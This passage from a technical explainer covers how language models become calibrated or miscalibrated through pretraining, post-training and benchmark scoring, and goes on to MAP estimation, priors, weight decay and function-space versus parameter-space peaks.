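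The second step assumes that if a simple change to the model would have reduced the loss, pretraining would already have made it. This is much weaker than assuming that training reaches the maximum of the likelihood. Earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports the assumption by proving that minimising the loss over slightly larger networks removes any gain that smaller networks could have represented.

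The third step is to determine when the adjustment is simple. A language model writes one token at a time, so lowering the probability of all Paris-type answers means changing the probabilities from the first token on. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if it has access, at each point in the response, to the probability that the response will end up in the top class. Their main claim, which they present as a heuristic, is that a pretrained model will therefore be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of *its own answers* from the question alone, even if it can't predict which answer is correct.

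Three predictions follow:

- Pretrained models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Reinforcement learning can break calibration, because the theorem relies on cross-entropy training and gives no reason to expect calibration under any other objective.
- Chain-of-thought, where the model writes out reasoning before it answers, can break it too, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

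Nakkiran and colleagues tested them using models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses per question, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and grouped the responses by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or (for maths) with chain-of-thought, for a total of over 650 experiments.

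Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and size made no visible difference, even below a billion parameters. Models that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident. On the competition-style maths problems, each Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had six calibration errors, one for each combination of version (pretrained or post-trained) and response style. The smallest of the six was always below 0.03. The largest was always above 0.88, an error that occurs only when a model is almost certain of answers that are nearly all wrong.

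One comparison of post-training methods started from the same Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The version fine-tuned by cross-entropy on example conversations stayed significantly better calibrated than the version that then also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses of which people preferred one.

Chain-of-thought made pretrained models underconfident on maths. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct, but it often had only a modest plurality. The post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems.

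Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Where the add-on predicted this well, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did badly mostly in the chain-of-thought cases, where the original model was miscalibrated. The evidence is correlational and comes from 15 points on one dataset, but this is the test the theory could most easily have failed.

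The result applies to questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where the usual continuation is false. The answers tested were also short. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, examined text of up to 1,024 tokens. They compared a model's average log loss on human text with its average log loss on text it had generated itself, which should be equal if the model is calibrated. For pretrained models the two start close together, but the loss on generated text rises as the text gets longer. The model is trained to continue human text but in use continues its own, so small errors accumulate. The fitted trend implies that a model ten times larger has a calibration error only about 11% smaller for prose, but about half as large for code.

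### Calibrated and wrong

If a user asks a model for a person's birthday that isn't in its training data, the calibrated distribution gives each date a probability of about 1/365, and a response sampled from it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The probabilities are right, but the response gives the user a date without its probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew.

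Their paper turns this into a general lower bound on errors. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Any language model can then serve as a classifier: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test this classifier on a mixture of half valid strings and half random errors. The rate at which the model *generates* errors satisfies

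$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times (\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

If nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, as with people's birthdays, the classifier does badly and the model must make errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the set of strings above the threshold. The equivalent check for a weather forecaster is whether rain was as common as forecast on the days when the forecast exceeded, say, 20%. This is a weaker condition than the one the statistician Philip Dawid set for forecasters in 1982, which must hold at every level of the forecast. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the log loss as the probabilities of all the strings above the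 threshold are scaled up. If δ weren't zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss. Cross-entropy training therefore pushes δ towards zero, which strengthens the bound.

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound is approximately the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing used the same quantity to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms in the exact theorem lower this figure to 18% for 100 million examples and δ = 0. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can come close to this error rate, so the bound is nearly tight.

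By the theorem, a model that is calibrated on text and ignorant of a fact must make some errors about it. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed list of facts and otherwise abstains. Both are consistent with the theorem because they fit the distribution of text badly and have a large δ.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair response with made-up details.

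They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p > t. With t = 0.75 a mistake costs three points, and a 70% guess has an expected score of −0.2, so abstaining is better.

The proof about guessing is trivial, as they say. Whether benchmark scoring explains much of the hallucination in deployed models is an empirical question, which neither the proof nor the survey of benchmarks answers. OpenAI acknowledges in its public summary, *why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, keeps both halves of the argument.

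### When the training signal is a reward

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. This is still maximum likelihood, though on a different and much smaller set of text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates responses, a grader or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses with high scores. In a common form, the objective is the expected reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

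$$\max_\pi \; E_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose answer A is right on 70% of a set of questions and B on the other 30%, with nothing to tell the cases apart. The starting model is calibrated, so it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. Without the penalty, the average reward of a model that picks A with probability π is 0.3 + 0.4π, which is highest at π = 1, as under the absolute-error rule. With the penalty, at β = 0.1, the odds of A rise from 7:3 to about 127:1, so its probability rises from the calibrated 0.7 to 0.992.

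The optimisation has worked correctly, because always choosing A is the best way to earn the reward. But A is still right only 70% of the time, and the 0.992 is how often the model will choose A. The solution is a probability distribution, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* stresses, and someone who knew r and β exactly could reverse the calculation and recover 0.7. In practice, rewards combine many signals and training stops well short of the optimum, so nobody can do this for a deployed model. The results about maximum likelihood no longer apply, because the objective isn't the likelihood of any dataset and there is no distribution of data for the output to converge to.

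DPO is a partial exception because it maximises a likelihood, but it is the likelihood of people's choices between two responses. DPO uses the probabilities of the responses only to calculate that likelihood.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures the effect in six open models, testing each before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It takes each model's confidence directly from the probabilities of the four answer letters.

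| Model | Accuracy, % | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

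Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The Brier score, which doesn't depend on bins and also reflects accuracy, got worse in all six cases. Calibration error rose by 16 points on average, of which the chat format accounts for about 3 and the post-training itself for the rest.

The same team then showed the post-trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. The answers were the same in both cases, so the same share was correct, and the two sets of confidences can't both be calibrated.

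Two studies found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers left language models overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. The model's average confidence on competition questions rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) trained the same starting models by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and nearly all the sampled responses gave their final decision a high probability, so there were almost no better-calibrated ones to reinforce.

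Post-training also changes how models sample, which matters because semantic confidence is computed from samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to draw from a stated distribution and measured the share of probability they misplaced. In three model families, this share was 0.15 to 0.34 higher after instruction tuning. Another comparison started from a base model with a share of 0.20. Further pretraining on code gave 0.17, while instruction tuning gave 0.54, so additional training doesn't in itself make sampling worse. The pretrained models were poor samplers too, and all of them failed when the target had five outcomes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe models that correctly state a biased coin's 70% probability of heads when asked, but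 don't produce heads 70% of the time.

Training with a reward does not always do measurable damage to calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers. Despite the title, calibration error on 1,000 questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, well within chance. The training run was short, and Sahoo suggests that the model's earlier instruction tuning made it resistant. Refitting the output probabilities on 200 labelled questions then reduced the error to 0.042, so probabilities that no longer have their original meaning can still be useful as scores to recalibrate.

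One can also apply a proper scoring rule to a confidence that the model states after its answer. The reward then depends on how well that number matches the result, for instance by the Brier score. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this as the usual recent method and notes that rewarding correct answers alone doesn't produce calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the starting point matters a lot. With one such method, supervised training on calibrated confidence statements beforehand cut the calibration error on a maths benchmark from 29% to 9%. Under a proper rule, the best number to state is again the frequency of being right, at least on questions like those in training.

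Users of the leading models mostly can't tell which of these situations they are in. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no measurement of calibration.

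## Maximum a posteriori estimation: adding a prior

Maximum a posteriori estimation looks for the peak of the posterior. The evidence, the denominator in Bayes' rule, doesn't contain θ, so it has no effect on where the peak is. Taking minus the logarithm of the numerator gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_\theta \left[ -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) \; - \; \log p(\theta) \right]$$

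The first term is the log loss summed over the training set, as in maximum likelihood. The second is a penalty that depends only on the weights and is larger where the prior density is lower.

### Two priors and their penalties

The most common prior treats each weight as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. The densities multiply, so their logarithms add:

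$$-\log p(\theta) = \frac{1}{2s^2} \sum_j \theta_j^2 + \text{constant}$$

Statisticians call this squared penalty ridge regression, and machine-learning researchers call it L2 regularisation or weight decay. The name "weight decay" comes from the penalty's effect on gradient descent, where each step first multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that small weights are desirable because an overfitted model often has large weights that nearly cancel on the training points. The notes fit a polynomial with six coefficients to six points scattered around a parabola. The curve passes through every point but swings wildly outside their range.

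A Laplace prior, with density proportional to $e^{-|\theta_j|/b}$, gives the penalty $\frac{1}{b}\sum_j |\theta_j|$ instead. For one weight w with data loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, the estimate without a prior is w = a. A Gaussian prior with s = 1 halves this estimate, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. A Laplace prior with b = 1 moves it toward zero by 1, stopping at zero, so 3 becomes 2 and 0.5 becomes exactly 0. Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, gave the general condition for neural networks. At the minimum, the data loss is equally sensitive to every non-zero weight, and any weight with a lower sensitivity is zero, so training with this penalty also prunes the network.

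MAP estimation with a Laplace prior can set weights to exactly zero, but those zeros don't express a belief that the weights are zero. The prior gives probability zero to a weight being exactly zero, and so does the posterior. The zeros appear only because MAP reports the posterior's peak. A penalty alone also doesn't identify a prior. In least-squares problems, as *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) explains, the posterior *mean* under a prior can also minimize squared error plus a penalty, and that penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of the prior. Inferring the prior from the penalty therefore requires knowing whether the estimate is meant to be the posterior's mode, its mean or some other summary.

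The correspondence entered neural-network research in the early 1990s. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991), described the penalty term as "interpreted as a form of prior probability". David MacKay published a Bayesian framework for networks in 1992, and Williams borrowed its notation. The training objective is $\beta E_D + \alpha E_W$, where $E_D$ measures the misfit to the data, $E_W$ is the penalty, and α and β set the balance between them. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the posterior density. Buntine and Weigend also estimated the uncertainty of the weights and put error bars on predictions. MacKay fitted a Gaussian around the posterior's peak for the same purpose, so for all three, finding the peak was one step in approximating the distribution.

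### A prior that narrows as the dataset grows

The derivation uses the *summed* loss, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states the equivalence with that condition. Most training code averages the loss instead, and adds a penalty with a strength λ that someone has chosen:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Multiplying by N doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the first term into the summed loss and the second into $\frac{N\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Comparing this with the Gaussian penalty gives the variance of the implied prior:

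$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

With N = 50,000 and λ = 0.0005, Nλ is 25, so the prior's variance is 0.04 and its standard deviation is 0.2. With ten times as much data and the same λ, the standard deviation is about 0.063.

That prior cannot be a belief about the weights held before seeing the data, because its width depends on the number of examples, which is no evidence of how large the weights should be. Suppose 50,000 examples arrive first and 450,000 later. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior after the first batch becomes the prior for the second, and the result is the same as if all the data had arrived at once. But someone who keeps λ at 0.0005 for all 500,000 examples has to replace the original prior with one about a third as wide.

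One can also read the same objective as keeping the prior fixed, with variance 1/λ and a standard deviation of about 45, and raising the likelihood to the power 1/N. This also departs from Bayes' rule. The posterior peaks in the same place but is as wide as if the whole dataset counted as a single example.

The problem disappears if the penalty is inside the average, as in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024), because both terms are then divided by N and the prior stays the same for any amount of data. But "MAP" can refer to either convention. *Convergence Rates for the Maximum A Posteriori Estimator in PDE-Regression Models* (2024) defines its MAP estimator with an averaged loss and a separate penalty, so the implied prior depends on N unless the penalty's strength is proportional to 1/N.

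Even at a fixed N, it is unclear whose belief the Gaussian describes. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) calls centring every coefficient at zero "a statement of ignorance, not of knowledge". That is fair for the centre, but the width is a definite claim, since a standard deviation of 0.2 puts a weight of 2 ten standard deviations from zero. A doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), raises a further objection. If the prior and likelihood describe the data correctly, averaging the posterior over all possible datasets, weighted by their probability, gives back the prior. The usual Gaussian prior probably fails this test. Its density is highest where all the weights are zero, but such a network typically fits real data very badly, so the posteriors have low density there.

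The exact shape of the prior may matter less for predictions. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on El Niño forecasting, cites a 2021 result by Izmailov and colleagues that a Gaussian prior performs about as well as a logistic prior or a mixture of two Gaussians.

### When the prior decides the confidence

The one-weight classifier with two separable training examples had no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Adding a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 gives the objective

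$$2\log(1 + e^{-w}) + \frac{w^2}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 2/(1+e^w)$, which has the solution w ≈ 0.67. The model then gives each correct label a probability of about 0.66, whereas under maximum likelihood that probability tends to 1. Other widths give other answers:

| Standard deviation of the prior | MAP estimate of w | Probability of each correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
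| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 7.84 | 0.9996 |

Every row uses the same two examples. They favour a positive w, and the prior determines almost everything else, so a confidence of 0.66 or 0.98 mostly reflects the modeller's choice of s. The method does not guarantee that any of these figures is calibrated, and finding out which is closest to the true frequency would require more labelled examples.

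More data reduces the influence of a fixed prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and 200 examples that all follow the same pattern, the probability rises to 0.98. But suppose the modeller averages the loss and keeps λ at 0.5, the value that matched this prior for two examples. The average loss is the same function of w for two agreeing examples as for a million, so the minimum stays at w ≈ 0.67 and the probability stays at 0.66.

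### Flat priors

If the prior density is the same for every θ, its logarithm is a constant, so only the log loss affects the MAP estimate, which then equals the maximum likelihood estimate. With a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate approaches the maximum likelihood estimate as the variance goes to infinity.

The two estimates still mean different things, because a flat prior is a belief that equal-sized ranges of θ are equally probable. In the three-test example both estimates are 1, but anyone who holds the uniform prior must accept the 6% probability that the pass rate is below one half. Reporting the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't commit anyone to such a probability.

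A flat density over weights that can be any real number isn't a probability distribution, because its integral is infinite. The posterior is often a proper distribution anyway, but not in the two-example classifier. Its likelihood approaches 1 as w grows, so the area under the likelihood is infinite and no posterior exists.

Restricting w to the range from −100 to 100 makes the prior proper, but the posterior then peaks at w = 100, a limit the modeller chose. This prior also makes near-certain predictions very likely before any data are seen. About 95% of its probability is on values of w above 4.6 or below −4.6, where the model gives one of the two labels a probability of more than 99% at x = 1.

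### Penalties without beliefs

A frequentist can use the same penalty without treating it as a prior. *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* (2017) gives two reasons for penalising a likelihood that don't involve belief. The penalty stabilises estimates when the likelihood is nearly flat, and it reduces their mean squared error. It biases estimates, pulling them away from the truth on average, but it also makes them vary less between datasets.

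In the three-test example, k passes give a maximum likelihood estimate of k/3 and, with a Beta(2,2) prior, a MAP estimate of (k+1)/5. Suppose the true pass rate is 0.8. Over many repetitions, the maximum likelihood estimates average 0.8, with a mean squared error of 0.053. The MAP estimates are biased downward, averaging 0.68, but their mean squared error is only 0.034. A frequentist can therefore prefer (k+1)/5 for its lower error, without assigning θ a distribution.

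The shrunken estimate has a lower mean squared error than maximum likelihood only if the true pass rate θ is between about 0.12 and 0.88. For a system that almost never fails, with θ = 0.99, its error is 0.040, against 0.003 for maximum likelihood. Frequentist analysis gives the error at each possible θ, but choosing between the two estimators still requires some view of which values of θ are plausible, which is the kind of information a prior contains.

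### Choosing the strength

The strength of the penalty, λ, is a hyperparameter, a setting that training doesn't adjust. Minimising the training loss over both λ and the weights would always give λ = 0, as Harvey and colleagues note, because the penalty can only add to the loss. Maximising the full posterior density over both the weights and the prior's width fails in the opposite direction. As a Gaussian prior narrows to a spike, its density at zero grows without limit, so the best solution is a network with all its weights at zero.

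The usual way to choose λ is to train once for each candidate value and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This is effectively a frequentist procedure, because it uses data to choose the prior. Harvey and colleagues found that researchers using the same method, prior and datasets had searched strengths from 1 to 10¹⁰ in some papers and from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in a later one. Ranges that don't overlap are hard to interpret as beliefs about the weights.

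A Bayesian who doesn't know how wide the prior on the weights should be can put a prior on the width too. This second prior can stay fixed while the estimated width changes with the data. Let α = 1/s² be the precision of the prior on the weights. For each α, the evidence $p(D \mid \alpha)$ is the likelihood averaged over the prior with that precision. The evidence is low if the prior is so narrow that it gives little probability to weights that fit the data, or so wide that most of its probability goes to weights that fit badly. MacKay's evidence framework picks the α with the highest evidence and then fits a Gaussian around the most probable weights for that α.

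The alternative is to integrate over α first, which gives a single prior on the weights, and then find the peak of the resulting posterior. MacKay (1996), in *Hyperparameters*, argues that this is worse, although it seems more principled because it uses no approximation before finding the peak. In his main example, an experimenter measures a property of four widgets, with noise of standard deviation 1, and gets 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The true values come from a Gaussian centred on zero, whose standard deviation could be anything from 0.1 to 10. A second version adds four unmeasured widgets.

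| | α, optimised | Estimate for the 3.2 reading | α, integrated out first | Estimate for the 3.2 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four measured widgets | 0.124 | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 0.145 | 2.8 ± 0.9 |
| Four more, unmeasured | 0.124 | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 79.2 | 0.040 ± 0.11 |

The unmeasured widgets contain no information, so they shouldn't affect the estimates for the others. But integrating over α first shrinks those estimates almost to zero and makes their error bars tiny, because narrow Gaussians have very high peaks in many dimensions. MacKay compares two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions whose widths differ by 1%, and the narrower one is about 20,000 times as dense at its centre. Integrating over α mixes Gaussians of all widths, and the narrowest ones determine where the peak is, even if they hold little of the probability.

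The same thing can happen in neural networks, which also have many weights that the data barely constrain. Williams integrates over the prior's strength first, and deals with the problem by no longer counting a weight as a parameter once it reaches zero. He warns that the network would be over-regularised without this correction.

The evidence framework requires that the data not be wildly inconsistent with the model and that they determine enough parameters to constrain α, although MacKay suggests that as few as three can be enough. His theory covers linear models with Gaussian noise, and he expected it to apply to non-linear ones too. The journal version, *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (1999), reaches the same conclusion about the two methods.

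For a modern network, the integral that gives the evidence is infeasible to compute, so researchers maximise a lower bound on it, computed from a simple approximation to the posterior. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, show that this can fail badly when there are far more weights than examples. They fine-tuned an image classifier with over a million weights on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bound was higher for a solution that stayed close to the prior and had a test accuracy of 28.6% than for another with 87.3%.

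Their remedy is to multiply the likelihood term by the number of weights divided by the number of examples. This cut one method's search for the right prior strength from more than 88 hours to under 3, with comparable accuracy. The multiplier is equivalent to treating each example as if it appeared many times in the dataset, more than a thousand times in the CIFAR-10 case. The resulting prior is useful for prediction, but it is not the one we would select using the evidence from 1,000 images.

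## Why the most probable weights need not give the most probable function

MAP estimation finds the peak of a posterior density. A density can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. For the system that passed three tests out of three, the Beta(5,2) posterior has its peak at a pass rate of 0.8, where the density is about 2.46. Any exact pass rate, including 0.8, has probability zero, and only ranges have positive probability. The range from 0.79 to 0.81 has a probability of about 0.02 × 2.46, or 4.9%.

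So "the most probable pass rate is 0.8" can only mean that, among very short intervals of equal length, the one around 0.8 has the highest probability. Whether two intervals have equal length depends on the scale.

### The same pass rate in log-odds

People often write a probability θ as log-odds, φ = ln(θ/(1−θ)). A pass rate of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 1.39 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. Changing the scale doesn't change what anyone believes. The 11% probability that the pass rate is below one half becomes an 11% probability that φ is negative. But the density changes, because equal steps in φ aren't equal steps in θ:

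$$p(\varphi) = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

For log-odds, the factor on the right is θ(1−θ). An interval of length 0.1 in φ covers 0.016 of pass rate around θ = 0.8, and has a probability of 3.9%. Around θ = 5/7 it covers 0.0204 and has a probability of 4.6%, although the original density is lower there. The full density is

$$p(\varphi) = 30\,\theta^4(1-\theta)\cdot\theta(1-\theta) = 30\,\theta^5(1-\theta)^2$$

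which peaks where 5/θ = 2/(1−θ), at θ = 5/7. The same data and the same prior give a different peak on each scale:

| Quantity | Value at the density's peak | Pass rate this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, θ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of passing two tests in a row, θ² | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Log-odds | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Odds, θ/(1−θ) | 1.33 | 0.57 |

The maximum likelihood estimate describes the same model whichever scale is used for θ. The likelihood is the probability of the data, and changing the scale of θ doesn't change the data, so there is no stretching factor. Three passes out of three give an estimated pass rate of 1 on every scale, although that rate is infinite in log-odds. The online notebook *Transformation properties of the likelihood and posterior* checks this by fitting the width of a bell curve to 15 random numbers. Maximising the likelihood over the standard deviation gives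 1.1476, and maximising it over the variance gives its square, 1.3169.

MAP has this problem even with a flat prior, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Under the uniform prior on θ, the MAP estimate after three passes is 1. With the same prior and likelihood converted to log-odds, the posterior peaks at a pass rate of 0.8. MAP with a flat prior therefore equals maximum likelihood only on the scale where the prior is flat.

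Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian Estimation on Manifolds*, explains why people are surprised that a density's peak can move when the coordinates change. With a finite list of options, asking which is most probable has one answer. For a continuous quantity, the density's peak instead marks the tiny cell most likely to contain the true value, and each coordinate system cuts the space into different cells. Jermyn's example is a two-dimensional bell curve with density proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)}$. In x and y, the peak is at the centre. In polar coordinates (distance r from the centre and angle), the peak is at r = 1/√2 and the angle is undetermined.

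### From weights to functions

Like a choice of scale, a network's weights are one way of writing down the function it computes, and users care about the function.

The one-weight classifier with two agreeing examples shows the difference. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, the most probable weight was w ≈ 0.67, which gives each correct label a probability of 0.66. Now call that probability q and ask for its most probable value instead. The posterior density of w is proportional to $q^2 e^{-w^2/2}$. Changing from w to q divides it by q(1−q), which leaves

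$$\frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{-w^2/2} = e^{\,w - w^2/2}$$

The density over q peaks at q = 0.73, where w = 1, so this is the most probable classifier. The most probable weight instead gives q = 0.66. The posterior mean of q is 0.65 whether one integrates over w or over q.

Wolpert (1993), in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, worked this out for networks in general. He treats the network's function as a long list of numbers, namely its outputs for every possible input. In the simplest case, there are as many outputs in the list as weights. The density of the function is then the density of the weights divided by J(w), the size of the determinant of the matrix that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. J(w) measures how much a small region of weights expands when the network turns it into a region of functions. Taking minus the logarithm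 gives

$$-\log p(f_w \mid D) = -\log p(w \mid D) + \log J(w) + \text{constant}$$

Ordinary training with weight decay leaves out log J(w), which Wolpert calls a correction term. Finding the most probable function requires adding it to the loss.

His small example is a network with one output, tanh(w · x), where each input vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The correction to the loss is then −2 times the sum of log cosh(w) over the weights, which favors large weights. With one training example per input, the corrected loss has no minimum unless weight decay is added. With weight decay, the outputs at the minimum are further from zero than those from ordinary training.

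Because J(w) doesn't depend on the training labels, one can count it as part of the prior and leave the loss uncorrected. Wolpert argues that this changes the prior, and with it everything else one computes from the prior, including the average prediction and the prior strength that MacKay's evidence procedure selects. The uncorrected loss therefore doesn't find the most probable function under the original prior.

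The correction isn't needed for maximum likelihood or for averaging over the posterior. It also makes no difference for a model that is linear in its weights. J is then the same everywhere, so the most probable weights give the most probable function.

### Infinite densities

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, extended Wolpert's result from a finite list of inputs to a distribution $p_X$ over inputs. Their objective is

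$$\log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det \mathcal{J}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{J}(\theta) = E_{x \sim p_X}\!\left[J_\theta(x)^\top J_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $J_\theta(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs at x with respect to the weights. The distribution $p_X$ decides which inputs count when one compares functions. For an image classifier, it might cover natural images and ignore random noise. This is another choice that affects where the peak is.

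One illustration is a regression curve made of two bell-shaped bumps with heights $e^{\theta_L}$ and $e^{\theta_R}$, where both parameters have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. The data determine the left bump well and the right one poorly, and the most probable parameters give a visibly different curve from the most probable function. The prior alone shows why, since the most probable θ is 0, which gives a height of 1, but the most probable height is $e^{-1.2^2}$, about 0.24. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) makes the same calculation for image generators, where the most probable internal code need not produce the most probable image.

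Qiu and colleagues then tested both kinds of peak on a regression problem whose data came from the model itself, so that the prior and the noise level were exactly right. Maximising over functions gave lower test error than maximising over parameters across a wide range of dataset sizes, and its training error stayed near 0.1, the true noise level. When data were scarce, maximising over parameters fitted the noise and pushed the training error almost to zero. The function-space solutions were also flatter, so small changes to the weights raised the loss less. This is because a smaller determinant improves the function-space objective, and the determinant is small where the outputs are insensitive to the weights. But the advantage depended on the model being right. When Qiu and colleagues assumed ten times the true noise, the determinant term outweighed the data and the function-space solution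 underfitted badly.

In neural networks the problem is worse, because the density of the function can be infinite whatever the data are. This happens when two hidden units have identical weights. Raising one unit's incoming weight and lowering the other's by the same small amount then leaves the function unchanged to first order, which makes the determinant zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that any symmetry of this kind creates such points, and nearly all networks have them because their hidden units are interchangeable. A literal search for the most probable function therefore ends at a network with duplicate units, which may not fit the training set at all. Wolpert had found special cases, such as a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero. He read them partly as an argument for pruning, but also warned that the prior has to vanish at these points, or the data won't affect where the peak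 is.

To fix this, Qiu and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which keeps the determinant above zero. For large networks, they approximate the result by penalizing how much the outputs change when random noise disturbs the weights. The method beat ordinary MAP on seven of eight small regression datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained on a larger image collection, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.4%, held-out log loss fell from 0.18 to 0.15, and calibration error fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. These gains are modest, and Qiu and colleagues expect little more without a well-motivated prior.

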